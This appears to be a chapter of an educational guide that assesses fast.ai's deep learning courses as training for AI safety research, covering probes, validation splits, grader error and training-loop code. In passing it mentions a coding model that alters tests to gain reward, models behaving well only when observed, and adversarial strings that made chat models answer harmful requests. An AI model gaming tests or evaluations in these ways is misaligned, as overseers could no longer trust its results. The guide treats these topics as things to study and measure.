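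Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and other models, had about 150 million monthly downloads in mid-2026, according to pepy.tech's *transformers* page. That is more than 500 times as many as fastai had. Automated downloads inflate both figures, but the gap is so large that someone new to safety experiments is almost certainly more likely to need Transformers.

fastai's design also limits its use for language models. Its own text models build on AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Users have written connectors to Transformers, but current safety tools are mostly designed to work with Transformers or PyTorch directly.

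### The tools of safety experiments

Researchers who run safety experiments depend on libraries as much as fast.ai's learners do. Many fine-tune models with Transformers and TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on example answers, preferences or rewards. Interpretability researchers use TransformerLens or nnsight to read and change activations. For behavioural evaluations, researchers can use Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that runs a model on a set of tasks, gives it tools and scores the results.

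| Tool | Main use in an experiment | Something to check |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Custom training loops and probes | Whether dropout is off during evaluation |
| Transformers | Loading and running open models; general training | Which layers train, and at what rate |
| TRL | Fine-tuning on conversations, preferences or rewards | Which tokens count towards the loss |
| TransformerLens, nnsight | Recording and changing activations | Whether loading the model has altered its weights |
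| Inspect | Running and scoring behavioural evaluations | Which model grades the answers, and how often each task runs |

Several of these checks matter as much as freezing the model's body did in the bird experiment. In the 2025 versions of TRL, the basic fine-tuning tool normally computes the loss only on the answer if prompts and answers are stored separately, but it also counts the prompt in the loss if each example is one continuous text. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, a researcher who stored the insecure examples in one format and the secure ones in the other would be comparing models trained in different ways.

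TransformerLens has a similar problem. Its long-standing loading function rewrites some weights by default to make the model easier to analyse. The model's predictions stay essentially the same, but its internal activations change, so a probe trained on them may fail on activations taken directly from the Transformers library. In Inspect, the standard scorer that uses a model as a judge defaults to the model under test unless the experimenter names another, so in an honesty evaluation a dishonest model would grade its own answers.

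So it would be unfair to criticise the course simply for using a library. Plain PyTorch hides fewer choices, but it also makes it easier to forget a step. Some of what learners do with fastai also carries over to Hugging Face's Trainer, which, like Learner, combines a model, data and training settings. Trainer's callbacks are more limited than fastai's. They can observe training and request actions such as stopping early, but changing the loss usually requires supplying a custom loss function or modifying Trainer itself. Learners who have only used fastai may also expect to freeze the model's body first and vary the learning rate by depth, whereas Trainer by default trains every layer at the same rate.

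Howard also has learners work without fastai. In part 1, they use Transformers directly for the language lesson and write lesson 5's training loop with basic PyTorch operations. In part 2, they write a Learner and callbacks for miniai, which is the kind of code that `fine_tune(3)` hides. Someone who stops after part 1 has written a training loop but has not seen how a library builds its defaults around one.

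## Training habits learned on images and tables

In part 1, Howard teaches working habits as well as techniques. He tells learners to build a rough version of the whole pipeline, beat a simple baseline, and hold back validation data that resemble the data the model will be used on. He also has them choose a learning rate with a short test, experiment on small models, and study the model's worst mistakes.

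These habits don't depend on fastai or on images, but part 1 teaches them mostly on tasks where every example has a fixed label and one number measures success. Safety researchers often have to build the measure themselves, which limits how far they can rely on each habit.

### A rough result on the first day

In lesson 6, Howard enters a Kaggle competition to sort photos of rice plants into ten categories, mostly diseases. According to the transcript *Lesson 6*, he shrank the photos to 128 pixels square, fine-tuned a small, fast network for about a minute, and immediately submitted its predictions. The entry ranked in the bottom fifth. Howard considers this the real start of the work, because he can now try to do slightly better the next day. He says one of the biggest mistakes he sees on Kaggle, at every level of experience, is spending months perfecting an entry before submitting anything.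 He describes a distinguished practitioner whose team spent a whole three-month competition on one elaborate method and came last.

The habit suits behavioural evaluations well. Before writing 200 scenarios, the experimenter can write three, run each five times, pass the transcripts to the grader and draw the graph she hopes to publish. Fifteen runs are far too few for a conclusion, but they may show that the model never opens the email tool because the tool's description contains an error, or that the grader counts every refusal as a violation. If the model breaks the rule in all fifteen runs, the scenarios are probably too easy to fail and will not distinguish one model from another. These faults take little work to fix at this stage.

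Kaggle also scores entrants against hidden answers, and it holds back part of the test data until the competition ends. Howard likes this because "you can't hide from the truth." A new safety experiment has no answer key, so a rough result that happens to fit the researcher's hypothesis may survive because nothing contradicts it. She should treat the first fifteen runs as a test of her setup and leave them out of the final count.

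### Baselines from lessons 5 and 6

In lesson 5, as Howard describes it, learners start with a single-layer regression model, then add a hidden layer, and then build a deep network. Each model's score is the baseline for the next. Learners also use the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, to make yes-or-no predictions.

In Lesson 6, Howard takes an even simpler approach, predicting who survived the Titanic with one rule: women lived and men died. The rule is wrong for 21.5% of the validation passengers. A decision tree with one further split for each sex is wrong for 22.4%, and a larger tree for about 18.3%. These figures fit a validation set of 223 passengers, which would mean the small tree made only two more mistakes than the single rule. Howard says that such a difference can't be distinguished from random variation in so small a set.

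A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random portion of the rows, and each split is chosen from a random selection of columns, so the trees make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them. The course page *Random forests* stresses that the method needs almost no preparation of the data. Howard starts with a random forest on almost any table because it is so hard to get wrong. On the Titanic data, the forest scored about the same on Kaggle as a single tree.

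Safety researchers rarely study tables, but a random forest can help them check whether superficial features of a dataset reveal its labels. For the honest-or-lying probe, the researcher could make a table with the length of each prompt, its last character and its number of question marks. If a forest can predict the labels from these columns, the dataset has a leak. A *feature importance* plot, which adds up how much each column improved the forest's splits, would then show which columns to investigate. Howard once used such a plot in a credit-scoring job to pick out about thirty promising columns from a very large table within two hours of starting.

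### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of why strong baselines matter. It tests a popular interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*. Nearly all the latents are zero for any given token. Researchers hope each one stands for a recognisable concept, such as "living room". If so, a probe trained on latents should work better than one trained on raw activations when data is scarce or messy.

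Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for probes, such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and saved the layer 20 activations at the last token. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard methods, choosing from ten settings for each method.

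The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For most of the comparisons, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score on each task and recorded its test score, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing by test score would have favored the set with more candidates.

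| Condition | What the researchers varied | What the autoencoder probes added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
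| Changed inputs | Translations, altered names and other shifts, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes when they combined each latent across all the tokens of a text, not only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the share of tasks that the autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they used a small attention mechanism to better combine the raw activations across tokens, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

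This is strong evidence against one use of sparse autoencoders, but the researchers say they are not judging the whole method. Probing tests whether latents help to detect a concept the researcher has already named. It doesn't test whether they help to find concepts nobody thought to look for. The autoencoders also date from 2024 or earlier. Among eight designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

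A graduate of part 1 could have run the most important baseline, logistic regression, which is lesson 5's linear model with a sigmoid applied to its output. But recognizing that a fair comparison needed a baseline with attention across tokens takes knowledge of transformers that part 1 does not teach. The course shows learners why to ask for a baseline but gives them less help in judging whether they have picked the best one.

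### Validation sets and the drivers in the photos

Like the bird script, the standard fastai code for telling cats from dogs, reproduced in *How my pet cat taught me a lesson about validation data* (2022), holds back a random 20% of the photos. Howard warns in lesson 4 that random splits often mislead. His co-founder Thomas covers the problem more fully in *How (and why) to create a good validation set* (2017), which recommends considering how the data the model will be used on will differ from the training data, and holding back data that differ in the same way.

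One of Thomas's examples is a competition to predict grocery sales in Ecuador for the second half of August 2017. A random split would let a model fill in a missing Tuesday from the Monday and Wednesday around it, which is much easier than predicting the future. Thomas would hold back the first half of August and train on everything earlier. In another competition, entrants had to recognise from photos whether drivers were texting, eating or watching the road. An insurance company needs a model that works on new drivers, so all the photos of any one person should be on the same side of the split. In a contest to identify fish, all the photos from any one boat should also be kept together. Howard adds in lesson 4 that many entrants' models identified the fish from the boat, because certain boats tend to catch certain species.

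Thomas also warns against relying on cross-validation, which holds back each portion of the data in turn. If the portions are random, every driver still appears in both the training and validation data. The same objection applies to a shortcut Howard mentions for random forests, testing each tree on the rows randomly left out of its training data.

In a probe experiment, topics can play the same role as the drivers. In an invented example, a researcher wants a probe that tells a model's true statements from its false ones. She collects 200 statements on each of six topics, and half of the 1,200 are false. But falsehoods about geography, chemistry and sport were easier to produce, so 80% of the statements on those topics are false, compared with 20% for history, medicine and law.

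She splits the statements at random and gets an AUC of 0.86. Then she trains the probe on five topics and tests it on the sixth, and repeats this until each topic has been the test:

| Test data (invented figures) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random 20% of all statements | 0.86 |
| Geography | 0.81 |
| History | 0.70 |
| Chemistry | 0.63 |
| Sport | 0.57 |
| Medicine | 0.52 |
| Law | 0.49 |
| Average of the six unseen topics | 0.62 |

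The random split let the probe learn that statements about chemistry are usually false. A classifier using only the topic would reach an AUC of 0.80. Such patterns don't help on an unseen topic, and the probe's average AUC drops to 0.62. Even that figure is rough, because the six results vary enough to give their average a standard error of about 0.05. If the researcher wants to use the probe on any subject, she should report the scores for unseen topics. In the next version, she should also balance true and false statements within each topic.

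Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of this kind. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and further checks showed that it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who had tested only in English might have reported that the latent detected the idea of a living room, rather than the English phrase.

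For some safety questions, researchers cannot fully follow Thomas's advice. The insurance company can photograph new drivers, but a researcher who wants to detect a model's spontaneous lies usually has only lies that she instructed the model to tell, and no verified spontaneous ones to hold out for testing. She can test the probe on new topics, languages and kinds of instructed lie, and each test it passes makes it more credible. She is still assuming that it will also work on spontaneous lies, and she should report that assumption.

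### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate finder, which Howard credits to the researcher Leslie Smith, runs a short mock training while raising the learning rate. At first the updates are too small to change the loss much. Then the loss falls, and it climbs again once the updates overshoot. Howard finds fastai's suggested values a little cautious, so he instead picks the highest rate at which the loss is still clearly falling. For his first rice model, this was about 0.01.

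The same test works on a language model because it needs only a loss that responds to training. In lesson 4, Howard uses Hugging Face's Trainer without a learning rate finder, and recommends starting with a very low rate and doubling it until training fails. A simple probe usually needs neither method, because standard logistic regression software finds the weights without requiring a learning rate.

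The learning-rate finder can undermine the control in the insecure-code experiment. It might suggest 0.0001 for the flawed code and 0.0002 for the secure code. If the researcher follows both suggestions, the two copies of the model will differ in learning rate as well as data, and either could explain a difference in their behavior. The finder also measures only how quickly the model learns to write the code, while the researcher cares about its answers to unrelated questions. A high rate might make those answers generally confused, and a grader could mistake the confusion for hostility. It would be safer to use one rate for both copies, then repeat the whole comparison at half and double that rate.

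Howard says he never uses automated searches over settings, preferring to form a hypothesis and test it on a few cases. To learn whether squeezing photos into a square works better than cropping them, he tried both on one or two versions of each main type of network. This took twenty minutes, and the same method did better every time, so he didn't test it further. This is a good scientific instinct, and it saves a lot of computing. But a researcher comparing two methods has to tune them about equally. If she spends a week tuning her own method and runs the baseline on its default settings, she can't tell whether the method or the tuning made the difference. Kantamneni and colleagues' ten settings for every method are therefore a better model for research than Howard's single well-chosen rate.

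### One-minute experiments

Howard thinks the two things that matter most in a competition are a good validation set and trying ideas quickly. He asks what he can train in about a minute, and talks of trying eighty things. In the rice competition, each pass through the data took about four minutes on Kaggle's machines. Most of that time was spent reading full-size photos, so he saved smaller copies, which made training four times faster with no loss of accuracy. Quick experiments then showed that switching to ConvNeXt, a newer type of network, cut the error rate from 12% to 4.5%, while cropping or padding the photos made hardly any difference.

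Probe research benefits from the same trick. Running a language model over thousands of statements is slow, but the researcher only has to do it once if she saves the activations. She can then train a probe on a different layer or different topics in seconds. For fine-tuning, she can debug the code on a model with a few hundred million weights before paying to train one with tens of billions.

In his own experiments, Howard also doesn't set a random seed, which would fix the computer's random choices. He runs the same code several times to see how much the result changes by chance, so he can judge whether a modification has really helped. He sets a seed only in notebooks he plans to share, so that readers get the numbers he describes. A safety researcher can measure the variation and keep the results reproducible by running five recorded seeds and reporting all five results.

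Small models become a problem when they cannot do what the researcher wants to study. For example, to behave well only under observation, a model has to notice clues that it is being tested, work out what the testers want and act on both. A model too weak to follow the scenario will pass a test for this behaviour, but that result is almost no evidence about a stronger model. The researcher can still use the small model to find bugs, but she needs a large one to answer her question. Often she can use the large model only through a company's paid service, which may not let her read activations or change weights, and an experiment that took a minute on the small model may become expensive.

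### Cleaning data with a model

In lesson 2, Howard trains a classifier for grizzly, black and teddy bears on photos from a web search, then uses its mistakes to find bad data. Most people would clean the dataset before training. According to the transcript *Lesson 2*, he first looks at a *confusion matrix*, a table of true categories against predicted ones. The model misclassified two grizzlies as black bears and two black bears as grizzlies, but made no mistakes with the teddies.

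Next, Howard sorts the photos by loss. One photo labeled "black" comes near the top because the model gives a 96% probability that it shows a grizzly. If the remaining 4% all goes to "black", the loss is about 3.2. A photo that the model classifies correctly with only 66% confidence has a loss of about 0.4, and can also appear high in the list when the model makes few mistakes. Howard then goes through the worst photos in a fastai tool that lets him delete or relabel each one. He admits he does not know enough about bears to tell whether the photo labeled "black" shows a grizzly.

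Kantamneni and colleagues used much the same method on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to sentences that were labeled grammatical but looked wrong, and most of these turned out to be ungrammatical. Logistic regression picked out such sentences too. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a similar check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13%. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore come from the language models, so 25% probably overestimates the share of wrong labels.

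In another of the 113 datasets, the task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Logistic regression also relied on punctuation. Finding a flaw like this requires looking at the examples, but it doesn't require an interpretability method.

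Inspecting errors, which for a safety researcher means reading transcripts, is probably the most useful habit she can take from part 1. But it can inflate her score if she edits the validation set as she goes. In a hypothetical case, a probe classifies 90% of 1,000 answers correctly, but 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The probe therefore disagrees with 140 labels and appears to be 86% accurate. The researcher checks those 140, corrects the 45 that are wrong, and gets 90.5%, which is close to the true figure. But if she also deletes 45 of the remaining disagreements as "too ambiguous", the score rises to almost 95%. She can avoid this by setting the rules for deletion beforehand and applying them to every answer, including those the probe got right. Howard's related advice in lesson 4 is never to delete outliers without finding out where they came from.

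### What safety research took from vision

Several ideas that safety researchers now apply to language models came from work on images. This is one reason someone who wants to study chat models might spend weeks training models on pictures of bears and rice.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photo too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Researchers called such inputs *adversarial examples* and spent much of the following decade developing attacks and defences. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used a related method to find strings of characters that led chat models to answer harmful requests.

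*Shortcut learning* has a similar history. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term for models that succeed by a rule that fails outside the training data, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it. The probe that learned which topics contain falsehoods had learned this kind of shortcut. That year, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI also published a series of studies on *circuits*, groups of connected units that carry out a recognisable step. For example, they traced how a unit for cars in an image classifier combined units for windows and wheels. Mechanistic interpretability of language models grew partly out of this work.

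By 2026, most of this research had moved to language models, so its origins in vision do not make an image course the best preparation. Vision is still a good place to practise, because learners can train an image network in a minute and see at a glance whether it has misclassified a cow as a bird. By contrast, deciding whether a chat model has deceived someone may require reading a long transcript and debating what it shows.

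### When the score itself is uncertain

Even the language tasks that *Practical Deep Learning* lists for part 1, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment, have fixed answers. In lesson 4's patent competition, the model rates the similarity of two phrases with one number, and Kaggle tells entrants how it will score that number. But a chat model can answer a question about a quarrel at work in many ways, and an experimenter measuring hostility has to decide which answers count as hostile.

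The model she uses as a grader will also make mistakes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are hostile. A grader that catches 90% of hostile answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others reports 36 real cases and 48 false ones. The measured rate is 8.4%, more than double the true 4%. To check for these errors, she can have people label a sample of the answers, including some that the grader passed, and compare their labels with the grader's in a confusion matrix like the one in Lesson 2. She should do this separately for each model she compares, because a model with an unusual writing style might cause more false alarms than the others.

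Prompts add another source of variation. A bear classifier receives only a photo, but a chat model may answer differently if the experimenter reorders the options or makes the request more polite. If five reasonable wordings of the same test give scores of 38%, 44%, 50%, 55% and 63%, reporting only one would mislead readers. The experimenter should choose the wordings in advance and publish the whole range.

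In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests, which raises its score while its work gets worse. In lesson 4, Howard teaches the principle behind this, Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. But part 1 includes no reinforcement learning, so learners neither watch a model exploit a reward nor try to stop it.

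Even with a perfect grader and a fixed prompt, the number of questions limits what a score can show. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 40% to 60%. When two models each answer 100 separate questions, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so a gap of less than about fourteen could easily be chance. Halving these errors takes 400 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions often reduces the error of the difference with fewer questions. If their results differ on only 20 of the 100, and each model is right on about half of those, the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.5 points.

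Howard had far less noise in the rice competition, which supplied 10,407 training photos. With a fifth of them held back, an error rate of 4.5% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, so he could try dozens of ideas and trust an improvement of two points. The same method is risky on a 100-question evaluation. If an experimenter tries eighty prompts that all have a true score of 50%, and luck affects each one independently, the best will typically score about 62%. On 100 new questions, that prompt's expected score is about 50%, which is why Thomas recommends a separate test set.

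## Rebuilding the library from scratch in part 2

In part 2, Howard lets learners use code from libraries such as PyTorch only after they have written a working version of it themselves. According to the transcript *Lesson 10*, they start with Python, its standard library, matplotlib for plotting, Jupyter notebooks, and nbdev, which turns notebooks into Python modules. Anything they build that no library offers goes into miniai, their own training framework.

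Howard relaxes the rule where computing costs make it impossible to follow. The networks in Stable Diffusion took months to train on equipment worth millions of dollars, so learners build small versions with the same design and then load the large trained ones. They never build CLIP, an exception Howard mentions in the transcript *Lesson 24*. *Part 2 overview* therefore exaggerates slightly when it says that learners will use only Python and its standard library.

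In lesson 10, *Diving Deeper*, learners write a small matrix class and a random number generator. Howard uses the generator to demonstrate a bug that could spoil a safety experiment. When a program splits into two processes, both inherit the generator's state. *01 - Matrix multiplication from foundations* (Kemer, 2023) reproduces the course notebook, in which both processes draw 0.956. PyTorch's generator has the same problem, with both processes drawing 0.93. An experimenter who samples 400 answers from a model on her own computer by splitting the job across four such processes may get the same 100 answers four times. If half of them break a rule, she will report a standard error of 2.5 percentage points when the true figure is 5.

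### From three loops to the GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so Howard starts there. He takes five images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and a table of weights with ten columns, one per digit. To score an image for one digit, the program multiplies every pixel by its weight and adds the results. In plain Python this takes three nested loops:

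```
for i in range(5):             # images
    for j in range(10):        # digits
        for k in range(784):   # pixels
            c[i,j] += a[i,k] * b[k,j]
```

The last line runs 39,200 times, which took Howard's computer 448 milliseconds. He then replaces the loops one at a time. Below, the timings for five images are from his lesson, and those for 50,000 images are from the notebook that Kemer reproduces.

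| Method | What it does | 5 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python loops | One multiplication at a time | 448 ms | |
| Numba | Compiles the innermost loop to machine code | 0.27 ms | |
| Whole rows | Multiplies a row by a column in one operation | 0.66 ms | |
| Broadcasting | Scores an image for all ten digits at once | 0.14 ms | 663 ms |
| Einsum | Gives PyTorch the whole calculation in one line | | 15 ms |
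| PyTorch's own operator | Uses the ready-made multiplication | | 15 ms |
| Learners' GPU function | Computes many cells of the result in parallel | | 3.6 ms |
| PyTorch on the GPU | Uses the ready-made multiplication there | | 0.46 ms |

The page for lesson 11, *Matrix multiplication*, gives the total speed-up as around five million times. Howard gets this figure by multiplying two rounded ratios, 5,000 and 1,000. If the loops ran at the same speed throughout, they would need about 75 minutes for 50,000 images, which makes the final version nearly ten million times faster. But he ran the loops on a Mac and the GPU code on a remote machine, and the GPU timing leaves out copying the images over. The figure is good enough to show that Python loops are far too slow for training a network, but it would be a poor benchmark.

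Learners who repeated the exercise got different times. In *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication Using Numba and Broadcasting* (Bakshi, 2025), the loops took 1,090 milliseconds and the Numba version took 0.555. Both were slower than Howard's, but the ratio was similar. A month later, *The Evolution of Matrix Multiplication* (Bakshi, 2025) compared ten versions and found that their running times grow differently with the amount of data, so a speed-up measured on five images may not hold for 50,000.

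After each change, Howard checks that the new function gives almost the same numbers as the old one. This is a good habit for anyone who speeds up research code, because a faster function may return slightly wrong activations without ever raising an error.

People who run safety experiments constantly have to work out the shapes of arrays, though they will rarely write their own matrix multiplication. *Broadcasting* is PyTorch's way of combining arrays of different shapes. PyTorch compares the shapes from right to left, and two sizes are compatible if they are equal or one of them is 1. It then treats the smaller array as if it repeated along that dimension, without copying it. A 256 × 256 image with three colour values per pixel can therefore be multiplied by three numbers, one for each colour.

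Broadcasting can also hide a serious mistake. In lesson 13, Howard subtracts 10,000 labels from 10,000 predictions and gets 100 million results. The predictions have the shape 10,000 × 1 and the labels have the shape 10,000, so PyTorch subtracts every label from every prediction. Suppose there are two predictions, 1 and 0, and both are right. The squared errors should average 0, but this mistake produces errors of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Training on this loss pushes every prediction towards the average label. A researcher who trained a probe to detect lying this way might conclude that the model's activations contain no information about it.

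*Einsum* makes the shapes explicit by giving each dimension a letter. In `einsum('ik,kj->ij', a, b)`, PyTorch multiplies along the shared letter k and sums over it because k does not appear after the arrow. The same notation can apply a probe to a language model's activations. If `acts` holds activations for b texts of t tokens each, with d numbers per token, `einsum('btd,d->bt', acts, probe)` gives one score for every token in every text.

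For the GPU version, learners instead write a function that fills in one cell of the result without depending on any other cell, so the GPU can run many copies at once. For more practice with arrays, they build a grouping algorithm in lesson 12, *Mean shift clustering*. Howard compares this practice to learning times tables, since researchers who struggle with array operations have less attention left for the experiment.

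### Backpropagation with three weights

In lesson 13, *Backpropagation & MLP*, learners build a two-layer network. The first layer turns 784 pixels into 50 activations and applies a ReLU, and the second turns those into a single output. Howard first treats the digit as a quantity and uses the squared error. He admits that this makes little sense, because mistaking a 2 for a 9 then counts as worse than mistaking it for a 4. But squared error keeps the calculus simple, and learners switch to cross-entropy later in the lesson.

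*Backpropagation* computes the gradients by working backwards from the loss with the chain rule. Howard explains the rule with connected wheels. If the second wheel turns twice for each turn of the first, and the third turns twice for each turn of the second, the third turns four times for each turn of the first, because the rates multiply.

The spam model from earlier is small enough to work through by hand. With w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.2 and v = 0.5, its email of two links and one exclamation mark gave h = 0.4, a score of 0.2 instead of 1, and a loss of 0.64. Let z be the weighted sum before the ReLU, which is also 0.4 here. The backward pass starts with the score and multiplies one step at a time, which produces the gradients given earlier:

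| Quantity | Calculation | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| score | 2 × (0.2 − 1) | −1.6 |
| v | −1.6 × h | −0.64 |
| h | −1.6 × v | −0.8 |
| z | −0.8 × 1, because z is above zero | −0.8 |
| w₁ | −0.8 × 2 links | −1.6 |
| w₂ | −0.8 × 1 exclamation mark | −0.8 |

If z had been negative, the ReLU would have multiplied the gradient by 0 instead of 1, and this email would not have changed w₁ or w₂.

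*Finite differencing* checks a gradient without calculus. If w₁ is raised from 0.1 to 0.101 and the model is run again, the score becomes 0.201 and the loss becomes 0.638401. Dividing the change in loss, −0.001599, by the step of 0.001 gives −1.599, close to −1.6. The small gap appears because the loss curves slightly over the step. A much smaller step would not necessarily help. With PyTorch's usual 32-bit numbers, a step of 0.00000001 changes the loss by less than the computer can represent, so the estimated gradient could come out as zero.

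Finite differencing needs an extra run of the model for each weight. Howard's digit network has 39,301 weights, including the constants that each layer adds, so checking them all would take that many extra runs. Backpropagation gets every gradient in one backward pass. In practice, a researcher who has written a new loss checks a few weights and trusts the rest. Some university courses teach the same check. Rudzicz's *M31*, for example, has students write backpropagation for a toy network and verify it numerically.

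The same arithmetic helps when a researcher changes the update rule. In a simple form of *unlearning*, she reverses the sign of the update to increase the loss on material the model should forget. One reversed step on the spam email, again with a learning rate of 0.1, gives w₁ = −0.06, w₂ = 0.12 and v = 0.436. Both z and the score are now 0, and the loss has risen to 1. Every gradient for this email is also 0, so further steps on it change nothing. The reversed step has also lowered the score of an email with no links and one exclamation mark from 0.10 to about 0.05, which the researcher didn't intend. Unlearning experiments have to measure such side effects, since they occur even in a model this small.

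### One training loop for many experiments

Learners next organise this code into reusable pieces. In lesson 14, *Backpropagation*, they write their own version of PyTorch's Module, which tracks a network's layers and weights. They also write an optimiser and a data loader, which supplies the examples in batches.

Knowing what these pieces do makes it easier to read someone else's training code. For example, PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one until the program resets it. If a researcher forgets the reset, every update also includes the gradients from all earlier batches, which Rudzicz lists as a common bug. But many language-model scripts deliberately add up gradients from several small batches before updating, because one large batch would not fit in memory. Someone who has written an optimiser can tell the two cases apart by checking where the script updates the weights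 and where it resets the gradients.

If a researcher stores new layers in an ordinary Python list inside a Module, PyTorch does not register their weights, so the usual call that passes the model's weights to the optimiser leaves them out. The layers still run, but their weights keep their random starting values. She might then report that adding the layers made no difference.

Learners then build miniai's Learner. It uses callbacks as fastai does, but now learners write the code that calls them. A simplified version, leaving out setup and the loop over batches, looks like this:

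```
class Learner:
    def call(self, moment):
        for cb in self.cbs:
            if hasattr(cb, moment):
                getattr(cb, moment)(self)

    def one_batch(self, x, y):
        self.loss = self.loss_func(self.model(x), y)
        self.call("after_loss")
        self.loss.backward()
        self.call("after_backward")
        self.opt.step()
        self.opt.zero_grad()
```

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning on insecure code does less damage if the model stays close to its original weights. She can test this without touching the loop:

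```
class StayClose:
    def __init__(self, model, strength):
        self.start = [p.detach().clone() for p in model.parameters()]
        self.strength = strength

    def after_loss(self, learn):
        pairs = zip(learn.model.parameters(), self.start)
        drift = sum(((p - q)**2).sum() for p, q in pairs)
        learn.loss = learn.loss + self.strength * drift
```

The callback saves a copy of the starting weights and adds a loss penalty that grows as the model moves away from them. Setting `strength` to 0 gives her a control that runs the same code. Without `clone`, `start` would share memory with the current weights, so the drift would always be zero and she would conclude that the penalty has no effect. She can rule this out by printing the drift after a few updates.

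*Part 2 overview* lists callbacks that learners write, including MetricsCB, which records scores, and DeviceCB, which moves data to the GPU. A callback can also cancel the current batch or epoch, or the whole training run. A researcher could use this to stop two models after 500 updates each, even if their datasets differ in size.

Howard had already shown how flexible the design is in the 2019 course. According to its overview, *Deep Learning from the Foundations*, learners used callbacks to blend pairs of training images, soften the labels, and train about three times faster by using less precise numbers. They also wrote one optimiser class that covers nearly all common update rules.

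The drawback of callbacks is that the training loop no longer shows everything that happens in training. If one callback records the loss and another adds a penalty to it, the recorded loss depends on which runs first. Researchers who share a Learner therefore need to save the callbacks and their order with each result.

### Predicting noise

The image generator that learners build with these tools is a diffusion model. In Lesson 10, Howard explains its training with a picture of a handwritten 7. The program adds random noise to the picture, and a network is trained to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, so the training loop is the same as for any other network.

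The usual formula for adding noise to a pixel is:

noisy pixel = √a × pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is between 0 and 1, and lower values mean more noise. If a is 0.64, a pixel of 0.9 with noise of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.42. The network receives 0.42, along with the rest of the picture, and should output −0.5. If it outputs −0.3, the squared error is 0.04.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise to remove, subtracts a little of it, and repeats. Early versions needed 1,000 steps, and by the time of the lesson Howard could use 60. If the network also receives the digit's label during training, users can later ask for a 3 or a 7. Stable Diffusion replaces the label with a text description and works on compressed images to reduce computation.

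### Reading a paper for its main idea

In lesson 11, Howard reads a paper that had appeared that week on DiffEdit, a method for editing a photo by describing the change. He reads the abstract first and tells learners to stop there if the problem or the results don't interest them. Then he looks at the pictures and the introduction, skims the related work, and spends most of his effort on one intimidating equation. He looks up its symbols one by one and finds that it is just the mean squared error between the real and predicted noise.

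The paper's method adds noise to a photo of a horse and has the model predict the noise twice, first with the description "horse" and then with "zebra". The two predictions differ most where the picture would have to change, so their difference marks the outline of the animal. The program redraws only that area and keeps the background. A student asked whether the method works only for fairly similar pictures, and Howard agreed that it would fail if the whole image had to change, for example in colour. He set the method as homework, and a learner later posted an implementation in *Lesson 11 official topic*. In the same thread, another learner recommended giving ChatGPT a screenshot of any confusing equation, which is now a much quicker way to decode notation than Howard's search through symbol tables.

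Howard also skips the paper's theoretical analysis and pays little attention to its scores, because he can see that the zebra looks right. This works for someone who wants to use a method, but it is risky for someone who has to judge a safety claim. A picture can't confirm a paper's claim that a probe detects lies, so readers have to study how the researchers collected the lies, what baseline they used, and how many false alarms they counted.

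Later in the course, learners implement a 2022 paper by Tero Karras and colleagues, *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. Howard explains that its method scales the network's inputs and targets to a variance of 1. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.5 for the pixels and 1.2 for the noise, it is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 for the noisy picture, so the program divides the picture by 1.3 before passing it to the network.

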